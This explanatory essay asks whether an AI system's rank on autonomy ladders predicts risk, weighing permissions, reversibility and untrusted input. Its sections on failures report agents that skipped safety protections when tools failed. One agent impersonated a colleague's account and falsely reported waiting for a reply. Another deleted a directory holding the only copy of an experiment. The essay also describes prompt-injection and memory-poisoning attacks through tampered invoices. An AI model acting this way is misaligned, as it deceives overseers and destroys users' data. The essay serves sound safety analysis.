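# Does an AI system's place on the scale from fixed workflow to free agent show how risky it is?

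## What do ladders from workflow to agent measure?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result, and keeps choosing actions until it judges the task done. In a workflow, a developer has fixed the steps and their order in code beforehand, and a model does some of the work within those steps. Many products fall between the two. Developers and researchers sort them with ladders, which rank systems by how much the model decides, from fixed workflows at the bottom to self-directed agents at the top. Some writers also use a system's rank to judge how dangerous it is. Whether that is justified depends on what the ladders measure.

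### How a model becomes part of a program

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email, open a file or move money by itself. A program around the model, called the orchestration code or harness, assembles the model's input and acts on its replies. It acts through tools, which are ordinary functions that the developer has made available, such as searching the web, reading a file or issuing a refund. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in an agreed format. The orchestration code finds these in the reply, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input.

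Repeating that exchange makes a loop. In each cycle, according to *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), the model receives the user's request, the latest result and a summary of earlier cycles, then writes some reasoning followed by an action. The program runs the action and feeds back the output. The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no action in it. Developers commonly add their own stopping condition, such as a maximum number of cycles, according to *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from the AI company Anthropic.

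Control-flow autonomy is how far the model, rather than the developer's code, decides which step a program runs next. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A developer can write a loop that goes through the pages in turn and calls the model only for the summaries. Alternatively, the model can run the loop itself and decide after each page what to do next, in which case it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or stop early. The task is the same in both designs, but the model has more control-flow autonomy in the second.

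### The rungs

The best-known ladder of this kind is in *What are agents?*, Hugging Face's introduction to smolagents, its software library for building agents. The introduction defines agents as programs in which "LLM outputs control the workflow" (an LLM is a large language model). LLM outputs can control a workflow to different degrees, which the ladder marks with zero to three stars. A travel company's mailbox can illustrate each rung.

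The lowest level is the simple processor, which has no stars and the code pattern `process_llm_output(llm_response)`. The model summarises each message and the program files the summary. The program does the same thing next whatever the summary contains.

A router, such as `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()`, has one star. For example, the model labels a message as a sales enquiry or a complaint, and the program takes the matching branch of the two the developer has written.

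The two-star level is a tool call, in which the model picks a function from a list and fills in its arguments, as in `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)`. It might look up a booking or check the weather for a particular beach and day.

The multi-step agent also has two stars. It runs the loop described above, `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()`. The model looks up the booking, finds that the customer will arrive late, checks the weather for the new date, and decides when it has enough information to answer.

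Multi-agent systems, where one agent can start another (`if llm_trigger(): execute_agent()`), get three stars. So do code agents, which write their actions as small programs and can define new tools as they work.

Hugging Face offers the ladder as design advice and mostly recommends the lower levels. If two fixed branches cover every request that customers make, the developer should code those branches and avoid the errors of an unpredictable model. Giving the model more freedom is worthwhile only when nobody can lay out the steps in advance. The ladder has the right information for that choice, but it doesn't record what the functions do. A system that calls `run_function` gets two stars whether the function fetches a weather forecast or deletes the customer database.

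In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all at Hugging Face, adapted the ladder to make an ethical argument that risks to people grow as people hand over control. They kept five levels, removed multi-agent systems from the ranking because such a system can combine systems from different levels, and added a column headed "Who's in Control?"

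| Rung | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing that affects program flow | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Sets the basic flow | How functions are done | When |
| Tool call | Sets how functions run | What functions are done | How |
| Multi-step agent | Decides on repetition and stopping | What functions exist | Which, when and how |
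| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and runs new code | Nothing | Everything |

Mitchell and colleagues explain the levels as a decline in both user input and developer-written code, but one can decline without the other. For example, a person may approve every command a free-running agent proposes, so the user gives a lot of input while the developer's code controls almost nothing.

The top rung raises a different problem because it partly measures what an agent is permitted to do. A multi-step agent and a code agent can run the same loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. The code agent differs in the range of things its actions may do, which depends heavily on where the code runs and what it can reach from there. The wording in Mitchell and colleagues partly supports this reading. They define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints",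 and their discussion of security says that on the lower four rungs developers control the code an agent can access and can, for instance, block communication with third parties. But developers can also cut the network connection of a machine on which an agent writes and runs its own code.

Hugging Face's own software shows how much the restrictions on agents can vary within that one rung. By default, a smolagents code agent runs its programs in a special interpreter. The company's *Secure code execution* explains that this interpreter blocks any library the user has not authorised and caps the number of operations. Its *Python code executors* gives a default time limit of thirty seconds and warns that the interpreter is not a security sandbox (an isolated computing environment that limits what a system can reach). The company recommends remote sandboxes for untrusted code. A developer can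 move an agent into one by changing a single setting, and the agent keeps its three-star rating.

Anthropic divides systems into two categories, whereas Hugging Face ranks them on a ladder. Workflows are "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths"; in agents, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The distinction is similar to Hugging Face's, but the two sort some systems differently. In the workflow pattern that Anthropic calls evaluator-optimizer, one model call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats. If the critic's verdict decides whether the program runs another round, the design meets Hugging Face's test for a multi-step agent. Anthropic also counts orchestrator-workers as a workflow, although in that pattern a central model splits a task into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand and assigns them to other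 model calls.

Anthropic's later *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares a workflow to an assembly line, where skilled workers make decisions at each station but the overall flow stays as designed. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation likewise defines a workflow as a predefined sequence of operations that may include agents. All these schemes track who chooses the next step, but they differ in how much weight they give to choices made within a step.

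### Four things that control can mean

When people ask who controls a system, they may mean who chooses the next step, but they may also mean whether a person has to approve an action before it goes ahead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scale on the second meaning. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it work without its user's involvement, so an agent that often stops to ask has little autonomy, however freely it plans between stops. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy in much the same way. Hugging Face calls the quantity on its ladder "agency", while Feng and colleagues use that word for the capacity to act on the world, which depends on the tools an agent has.

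That capacity depends on what a system's tools and credentials allow it to read, change, send or spend. A developer sets these permissions separately from the control flow. An agent whose only tool is a search function can do nothing but search, however freely it plans.

Another question is whether anyone can undo an action afterwards, how fast, and at what cost. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that reversibility should be kept separate from approval. Designers decide whether a person must approve an action, but reversibility is a property of the action itself, so having three managers approve a payment doesn't make it easier to recall.

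People who work with agents seem to make these distinctions without any theory. Through interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that when software practitioners decide what to permit, they consider whether the action matches what they wanted and whether they could reverse it, as well as whether a rule allows it.

### Data flow and prompt injection

A program has a control flow, the order in which its steps run, and a data flow, the path information takes between them. For example, a payee's name goes from an email into the model's reply, and from the reply into a payment order. A developer can fix the order of the steps completely and still let an outsider supply the data that passes between them.

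Language models make this worse because instructions and data reach them through the same channel, as Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*. The operator's request ("find the bank details in this email") and the email arrive together as text. If the email contains a sentence telling the model to report a different account, the model may follow that instruction as though its user had given it, which is called prompt injection. The email is untrusted input, meaning any content the model will read that someone outside the operator's control can write.

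An injected instruction can attack the control flow by making an agent call tools that its user never wanted, or call them in a different order. It can also change a value while leaving every step in place. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that retrieves an invoice from Acme, a supplier, after an attacker has put their own account number on it. The planned sequence of actions is correct, but the money goes to the attacker. This attack doesn't need a hidden instruction, because a false account number on a convincing invoice is enough to fool the agent, as it would be to fool a hurried human clerk.

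### An invoice pipeline and a coding agent

Two invented systems show how far these properties can diverge. The first pays a company's suppliers:

```
for email in new_supplier_emails():
    payee, amount = model_extract(email)
    pay(payee, amount)
```

The developer wrote every step. For each email, the model returns a payee and an amount, and it cannot skip the payment, add another, or look at anything else. But the `pay` function holds the company's banking credentials, nobody checks a transfer before it goes out, and anyone who knows the address can email the mailbox.

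The other system is a coding agent. Its operator gives it a bug report and a copy of a code repository inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. The agent reads the code, writes programs, runs tests, changes approach, and continues until it judges the bug fixed. The container has no network connection and no credentials, and the operator resets it after each run. The model runs elsewhere, so the orchestration code stays outside the container, passing commands in and carrying the output back, as in the basic remote set-up that Hugging Face describes for smolagents. The operator can copy out the patch (the set of changes to the code), and nothing else is kept from the run.

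| | Invoice pipeline | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | The developer's code | The model |
| Rung in Hugging Face's ladder | Simple processor, no stars | Code agent, three stars |
| Approval of each action | None | None |
| What an action can reach | The company's bank account | Files in one container |
| Undoing an action | Asking a bank to recall a transfer | Resetting the container |
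| Who can write what the model reads | Anyone with an email account | Whoever wrote the repository and the bug report |

The pipeline is on the lowest rung and the coding agent is on the highest. The pipeline could arguably go on the tool-call rung, because in the version by Mitchell and colleagues the system at that rung decides how functions run, and the pipeline's model does supply the arguments of `pay`. But the code pattern for that rung also has the model choose which tool to call, and the pipeline's model has no such choice. Even on the tool-call rung, the pipeline would be two rungs below the coding agent.

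Other measures reverse the order. Safin and Balta rank systems on five levels by what they can perceive and affect. A system with sandboxed local tools is on the second level, and one that makes payments is on the fifth. Under Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy, the pipeline counts as highly autonomous because it runs without involving anyone.

In this pair, the system on the lower rung appears able to do more harm. One bad email can cost the company money, while a bad run of the coding agent ruins only a container that was due for a reset anyway. But it is easy to invent a pair of cases that breaks a rule of thumb, and among the systems people actually build, freer ones may still be riskier on the whole if developers tend to give the freest agents the most powerful tools. The comparison also leaves out how often each system goes wrong, which any estimate of expected harm would need.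 An agent that makes hundreds of choices in a run has more chances to make a bad one than a model that fills in two fields.

### Where the system ends

A system's rung also depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released in public preview on 11 June, runs automated jobs on code repositories. The user who sets up a job writes a file in two parts. The top part sets when the job starts, what it may read and which changes it may make, and the rest gives a coding agent instructions in plain English. One example in GitHub's documentation runs every day. It may read the repository's contents, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), but the only change it may make is to create an issue that reports on recent activity.

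Taken as a whole, the job is a scheduled task with a fixed trigger and a fixed kind of output, which puts it close to the bottom of any ladder. Its middle step is an agent that decides for itself what to look at and when to stop. Both descriptions are accurate, but the damage the job could do depends on its settings, not on which description is used. Repository access is read-only unless the workflow's author grants more, the agent can make only the changes that the file declares, and sensitive credentials stay outside the environment where the agent runs.

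The nesting also works in the other direction. Microsoft's *Using Workflows as Agents* shows developers how to wrap a complete workflow so that other software can address it like a single agent. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature of its coding agent in which the model writes a script that directs tens to hundreds of subagents. According to a table in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the model decides what runs next, turn by turn, with ordinary subagents, and the script decides in a workflow. But the model may have written that script a few minutes earlier for this one task, so the steps are fixed only once the script is written. The agents' tool calls go through the same permission checks and sandboxing in either mode. Claude Code users can change control flow and permissions independently.

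Even a complete diagram of a system's control flow, with every nested agent marked, would leave out many possible faults. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 problem reports from 13 software frameworks for building such systems and classed 783 of them as faults in a workflow's logic. Only about a quarter of these faults were visible in the control flow, as when a loop has no exit. The rest depended on what the individual steps do, such as whether a step has tools that its role should not include. The reports came from the frameworks' public issue trackers, so the count doesn't measure how much damage each fault did. It does suggest that a scheme based only on the order of steps will miss much of what goes wrong inside them.

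The invoice pipeline can change rungs in the same way. Suppose the model keeps misreading scanned invoices, so the developer replaces the single extraction call with a small agent that can open attachments, rerun text recognition and look up suppliers in a directory. The outer program still has the same three lines in the same order. The system is still a simple processor if we measure the outer program, but it is now a multi-step agent if we measure the extraction step. The `pay` function still receives a name and an amount, and still takes the money from the same account.

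## Why might risk rise as a model chooses more of its own steps?

Adding the small agent to the invoice pipeline gives the model new decisions, such as which attachment to open and which directory entry to trust. The model can get any of them wrong, and the developer did not work through them in advance. The best argument for judging a system's risk by its place on the scale starts from these extra decisions.

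### The argument from ceded control

Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case that risks to people grow as users cede control. They collected statements about what agents are, their abilities, and their benefits and harms from industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. They picked out the recurring selling points and settled on fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Then they considered how increasing autonomy affects each value.

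Mitchell and colleagues sort the effects into three patterns. Inherent risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, since a model can state a falsehood in a one-step system as easily as in an agent. Countervailing effects bring both benefit and risk. A more autonomous agent can save its user more time, for example, but its mistakes may take longer to trace and repair. Amplified risks are weaknesses that autonomy makes worse. Mitchell and colleagues put safety, security, privacy and flexibility (the ability to work with many other systems) in this group. Accuracy combines an inherent risk with an amplified one. A person can check and correct a factual error from a one-step system, but a multi-step agent may build further conclusions on it, and a fully autonomous agent may act on them.

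Mitchell and colleagues' analysis is qualitative. They didn't count incidents or test systems, and they based their ratings on their own judgement of the material, some of which comes from companies that sell agents. Their analysis gives reasons to expect more risk as a model chooses more of its own steps, but it can't show how much the risk rises or whether some other property matters more.

Parts of the paper's argument also depend on things other than control flow. Its table lists the risk of an assistive simple processor as minimal because a person reviews each step, but the invoice pipeline is also a simple processor, and nobody reviews its payments. The paper's example of an agent that could drain a bank account depends on someone having connected the agent to the account. The paper ends with a false alarm from 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet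 missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The episode is a good argument for human approval, but those computers ran fixed programs, so it doesn't show that a low rung is safe.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that agents which merely execute predefined workflows "may require minimal oversight", while those that act independently may need stricter verification and monitoring. Autonomy is only one of four dimensions in their scheme, so this doesn't commit them to judging a system by its autonomy alone.

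*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) links new threats to each of five levels of autonomy. Scripted chatbots, on the lowest level, carry little security risk. On the third level, where agents plan and act in a loop, the threats include misuse of tools and poisoned memory. But those agents also have external tools and a lasting memory, which the chatbots lack, so the survey can't show how much of the added risk comes from their freedom to choose their own steps.

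### More steps, more errors

Suppose a model makes a wrong choice at 1% of its steps, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one error in a run of N steps is then 1 − 0.99^N, since the chance of no errors is 0.99^N.

| Steps in a run | At least one error, at 1% per step | At least one error, at 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
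| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If a model has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error in a hundred-step run is about 63%. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% per step lowers that chance to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% if people then give the model tasks ten times as long.

Long runs often do harder work than short ones, so comparing three steps with a hundred is slightly biased against agents. Qi and colleagues' example of eight web pages gives a closer comparison because the task and tools stay the same. When code runs the loop, the model writes eight summaries, and if each has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 8%. When the model runs the loop, it also makes roughly eight decisions about what to do next. If those decisions have the same error rate, the chance rises to about 15%, and the whole increase comes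 from control-flow autonomy.

The formula gives the chance of an error in one run, but an operator has to deal with all the errors in a month. If the invoice pipeline handles 10,000 emails a month and misreads 1% of them, it makes 100 wrong payments. A coding agent that completes one hundred-step run a day makes about 3,000 choices a month, of which about 30 are wrong at the same error rate. Fixed pipelines are often cheap enough to run at high volume, so a system with few steps per run can produce more errors in total.

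### More possible sequences

Freedom also makes a system harder to test. If an agent has ten tools and takes five steps, it can call the tools in 10^5, or 100,000, sequences, while a fixed five-step pipeline has only one. At one test per second, trying every sequence would take about 28 hours. With ten steps there are ten billion sequences, and testing them all would take more than 300 years. These counts leave out the arguments the model fills in, which can vary without limit in a pipeline too.

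Some of the untested sequences would not have occurred to any developer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A program with one coded step for messaging Alex Turner could have failed to deliver the message, but it could not have renamed an account. The agent could because it was free to choose that action and had administrator access to the user accounts.

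The number of possible sequences is a poor guide to how many of them are harmful. Suppose one of the ten tools deletes files and the other nine only read them. Of the 100,000 five-step sequences, 40,951 include at least one deletion. If the developer removes the delete tool, the agent can no longer delete anything, but it still has 59,049 sequences to choose from, so its control-flow autonomy has barely changed.

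### Do errors really compound this way?

In real runs, errors are more likely after other errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which people had marked the first mistake. In the runs with labels for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. Some of this may be because any step is more likely to fail on a hard task.

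One error can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models tend to repeat mistakes already present in their own history. It estimates that similar failures made up 20% to 48% of all failures on three agent benchmarks, but acknowledges that judging individual steps is subjective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding, in which each step adds its own separate chance of error, is a useful baseline rather than a confirmed law, because runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

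This clustering only slightly lowers the chance that a run contains an error. If the average error rate stays at 1% but an error is twelve times as likely straight after another error, about 60% of hundred-step runs contain at least one, compared with 63% if errors were independent. What happens after the first error matters more. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, while the invoice pipeline has no later step that could detect a misread account number.

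Agents recover from some of their mistakes, but not reliably. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task after a first mistake in 30.5% of cases and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. Software-engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. Results were similar in *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in a simulated survival world. Most agents eventually overcame explicit error messages, but they lost track of details when no message prompted them. One model had 468 commands rejected before it managed seven valid ones.

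Multi-agent systems often have evidence of an error before they fail. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents do use such evidence.

Self-correction narrows the gap between long and short runs but doesn't close it. If agents recovered in 30.5% of runs with an error, 44% of the hundred-step runs in the table would still end badly, compared with 3% for a three-step pipeline that can't recover. A recovered run also isn't necessarily safe, because Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent solved the task. In one run scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory that held the only copy of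 a long experiment.

None of these studies compared agents with fixed pipelines that had the same tools and permissions. They show how errors spread within long runs, but not how much risk an agent adds when a pipeline could do the same job.

### When a safety check fails

A model's freedom to choose its next step matters especially when a tool fails. A program that scans a report and then uploads it will normally stop if the scan returns an error, unless its developer programmed it to continue. An agent can look for another way to finish the job, and may upload the report without scanning it.

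In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They wrote twelve tasks involving files, uploads and database queries, each requiring a protective step first, such as backing up a file before editing it. Over 756 runs, seven models attempted every task three times under each of three conditions: working tools, faults injected at random, and faults aimed at the tool that provided the protection. The researchers checked the actual files, uploads and queries instead of relying on the agents' reports.

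After a targeted fault, agents continued without the protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally. They did so in 9 of 247 runs with random faults, which affected the protective tool less often. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed its task, so anyone checking only the result would have seen nothing wrong.

Agents had the same tools in all three conditions, so extra permissions can't explain the detours. But the experiment tested only free agents, with no fixed pipeline for comparison. The runs without faults still allow a partial comparison. In 84 of these 251 runs, about a third, agents left out a required protection even though every tool worked. A pipeline with the backup written into its code would have made the backup each time. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that control-flow autonomy adds a risk of its own.

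That risk varied widely between models. DeepSeek Flash kept the protections in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults, while GPT-4.1 mini worked without them from the start in 25 of 36. Both had the same tools and freedom. Several of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the overall rates may not hold for newer ones.

The researchers also tested a remedy that leaves the agent's place on the scale unchanged. They added a gate that blocked each sensitive operation unless the required protection was in place. The agent could still choose any steps before that point. In a separate experiment of 864 runs, there were 97 losses of protection, none of them in the 576 runs scheduled to use the gate. However, the gate left some tasks unfinished. When the protective tools failed, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks if the gate simply blocked the operation, but 21 of 33 if the system also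 suggested a safe alternative.

A model that chooses more of its own steps may be easier to attack as well as more prone to accidents. *Breaking the Code* (2025) found that attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often, on average, when a model was placed in a coding agent. The agent also had tools that the model on its own lacked, so the increase may not be due to freedom alone.

### Teams of agents

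The top level of Hugging Face's scale also includes teams of agents. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that such teams found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. Two later studies examine why teams act less ethically.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would still leave the average at $1,445. The agents therefore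 had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

Teams of agents were less safe than single agents, but the gap varied by model and task. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models.

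The agents had nearly equal permissions. All of them worked in a shared folder and could run commands, and only the manager lacked tools for writing and editing files. The main difference between the teams and the single agents was how the work was divided. Team members were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found a problem, they were also less likely to fix it, because it was in somebody else's part. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding problems and fixing them statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. In the news task, these differences accounted for much less of the gap.

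This result doesn't fit the ladder well. A team sits higher than a single agent, but each coder on the team had a narrower job than the single agent and did harm partly by sticking to it. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with more freedom for one coder, the safety lead, which could change any file to fix a problem.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied groups of people who share a resource and each have their own agent. They compared these teams of agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. In one setting, researchers' agents had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5, against 64% for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. In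 larger teams, many agents never acted.

The coordinator and the team agents had similar tools, but the coordinator received every user's request, while each team agent began with only its own user's. Missing information was not the only problem. In a simulated clinic, agents often had the facts showing that a patient needed urgent care but still failed to book an appointment in time. Standing instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The study mostly measured how well the group's needs were met, which is related to harm but not the same thing.

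Both studies compare free agents with other free agents, so neither measures the step from workflow to agent. One remedy tested by Paliskara and colleagues comes closer to measuring it. In a setting where personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, agents often checked out before reading a message about what another user wanted. The researchers added a coded rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, but left it free to plan the order as it liked. They then reran episodes that had previously failed. With Opus 5, agents honoured the user's request in 73.1% of reruns with the rule and 45.5% without it.

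## How do permissions, reversibility and untrusted input shape the harm?

The coded checkout rule removed one harmful action without restricting the agents' other choices. A system's permissions do this on a larger scale by determining which harmful actions are possible. Reversibility determines how much of the damage remains afterwards. Untrusted input lets an attacker choose when the system does harm and what kind of harm it does.

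### Permissions limit what can go wrong

A model that goes wrong, whatever the cause, can do only what its tools and credentials allow. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of the guidance on language models from the software-security organisation OWASP, traces damaging actions to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. A mail tool that can delete messages has excessive functionality if the job only requires reading them. A database login has excessive permissions if it can change records that the system only needs to look up.

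The developer of the invoice pipeline could reduce its permissions by limiting `pay` to accounts on an approved list of suppliers. The steps would stay the same, but `pay` would reject a false account number.

Operators usually grant permissions once and leave them in place, whatever the model reads later. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, calls this a mismatch between trust and authorisation. The same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or, after it reads a hostile message, collect password-reset links.

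Shi and colleagues also argue that no general procedure can tell in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever take a forbidden action. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, and mathematicians have proved that no method can determine for every program whether it ever stops. A developer can still check a particular simple system, like the pipeline, by reading its code, which is an advantage of the lower rungs. But a developer who removes every means of deleting a file doesn't need to predict whether the agent would have deleted it. Removing every means is harder with code agents, because a tool that runs any program lets the agent do anything a program can do with the machine's credentials.

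### Kinds of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Cancelling a ticket for a fee |
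| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Asking a bank to recall a transfer |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Sending private data to a stranger |

An action is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup therefore can't undo a leak, and deleting a public message doesn't undo its effect on people who have already read it.

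Restoring a file exactly as it was can still erase other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else later edited a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later one. A method that merged the changes kept the later edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

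The same action can also belong to different classes in different settings. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box. Reopening the tab restored the text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers. These small tests used made-up files and were chosen to check particular claims about recovery, so they don't show how often recovery fails in ordinary use.

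Classifying actions takes judgement too. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register of 536 tools puts 333 in the no-effect class and 115 in the irreversible class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the register, and most of the others were more severe.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes and count a settled payment as irreversible, although a bank can sometimes recover part of the money. They argue that how hard an action is to undo depends on the tools an agent uses, not on how well it plans, so even a better planner can't unsend an email. Their proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but it shows why reversibility doesn't depend on a system's rung. A payment is equally hard to recall whether a model or a line of code triggered it. A designer can still lower the risk by putting irreversible actions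 last, when a mistake is more likely to have been caught.

Recovery also requires knowing what to repair. If an agent acts on a stored fact that later turns out to be false, somebody has to trace every decision that used it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that this kind of rollback was among the rarest capabilities in the systems it covered, and that the ability to undo effects outside the system, such as payments and deletions, was rarer still.

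### An attacker can choose the action

An attacker can do more damage than an accidental error because the attacker picks a valuable action and a convenient moment, and can repeat whatever works. The British cyber-security agency NCSC, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using. The agency advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of hoping for a complete fix.

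The attacker doesn't need to influence which step comes next. In the invoice pipeline, the model never picks a step, but the payee it extracts determines where the money goes.

Some descriptions of harmful injection don't cover this case. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), any harmful injection must either send private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability that the agent was not given. A hidden instruction that makes the pipeline's model report the attacker's account would do neither, because no private data leaves the company and `pay` is a capability the pipeline is supposed to have.

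Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, distinguish three routes from untrusted data to harm. An agent may mistake an outsider's instruction for its user's. It may carry data somewhere the data should not go, even though every tool call matches what the user wanted. Or untrusted data may bias its judgement without containing any instruction. For example, a model reviewing a paper might score it too highly because the paper includes a claim that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field.

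Qu and colleagues require, for sound judgement, that a model's decision stay the same when text with no bearing on the right answer is added to the material it must assess. They write this as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J is the model's decision, q is the user's request, d is the material and δ is the added text. A program that calls a model once to score a paper can fail this test as easily as an agent can.

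An attack can also take effect some time after the agent reads the untrusted input. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves the details of a tampered invoice on Monday, including the attacker's account number. On Tuesday, its user makes a genuine request to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent sends the money to the attacker's account.

Blocking all untrusted data would stop much useful work. When Girrens and Wang prevented such data from driving sensitive actions, their system's completion rate for ordinary tasks on one benchmark fell from 53% to 29%. The invoice pipeline has the same problem because its purpose is to take payment details from outsiders.

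### Expected harm

A formula can show how these properties combine. For a system that makes n runs a month, the expected harm is:

H = n × Σ (p_error + p_attack) × severity × (1 − recovered)

The sum covers every harmful action that the system's permissions allow, so removing a permission removes a term. For each action, p_error is the chance per run that the system takes it by mistake, and p_attack is the chance that an attacker causes it. Severity is the loss before any recovery, and the last factor is the unrecoverable share of that loss. If errors and attacks differ in severity or recovery, each needs its own term. Control-flow autonomy is not a separate factor, but it can raise both probabilities.

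The figures in this example are invented. The invoice pipeline handles 10,000 invoices a month, and 1 in 5,000 is malicious, so it receives two malicious invoices a month. If 20% of these succeed, an average of 0.4 attacks succeed each month. Each successful attack costs £8,000, of which the company recovers 30%, so the expected loss is £2,240 a month.

The coding agent runs 1,000 times a month in its container and makes a destructive error in 5% of those runs. Resetting the container costs £2 for each of these 50 errors, or £100 a month. Even if the agent wrecked its container in every run, the resets would cost £2,000 a month, less than the pipeline loses to attacks.

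Suppose the operator gives the same agent live credentials for a customer database that has no backups. It still makes 50 destructive errors a month, but five of them now hit the database and cost £5,000 each, with nothing recovered. The other 45 still cost £2 each. The expected monthly harm rises from £100 to £25,090, although the agent has the same freedom and the same three-star rating.

| System | Calculation | Expected harm per month |
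|---|---|---|
| Invoice pipeline, attacks only | 10,000 × 1/5,000 × 20% × £8,000 × 70% | £2,240 |
| Coding agent in a container | 1,000 × 5% × £2 | £100 |
| Same agent, live credentials, no backups | 5 × £5,000 + 45 × £2 | £25,090 |
| Same agent, live credentials, backups that recover 90% | 5 × £500 + 45 × £2 | £2,590 |

Autonomy still matters in this example. If the developer hard-coded the live system's steps and this halved its errors, the expected harm would fall to £12,545. Adding the backups would save more, unless hard-coding the steps prevented about nine in ten errors.

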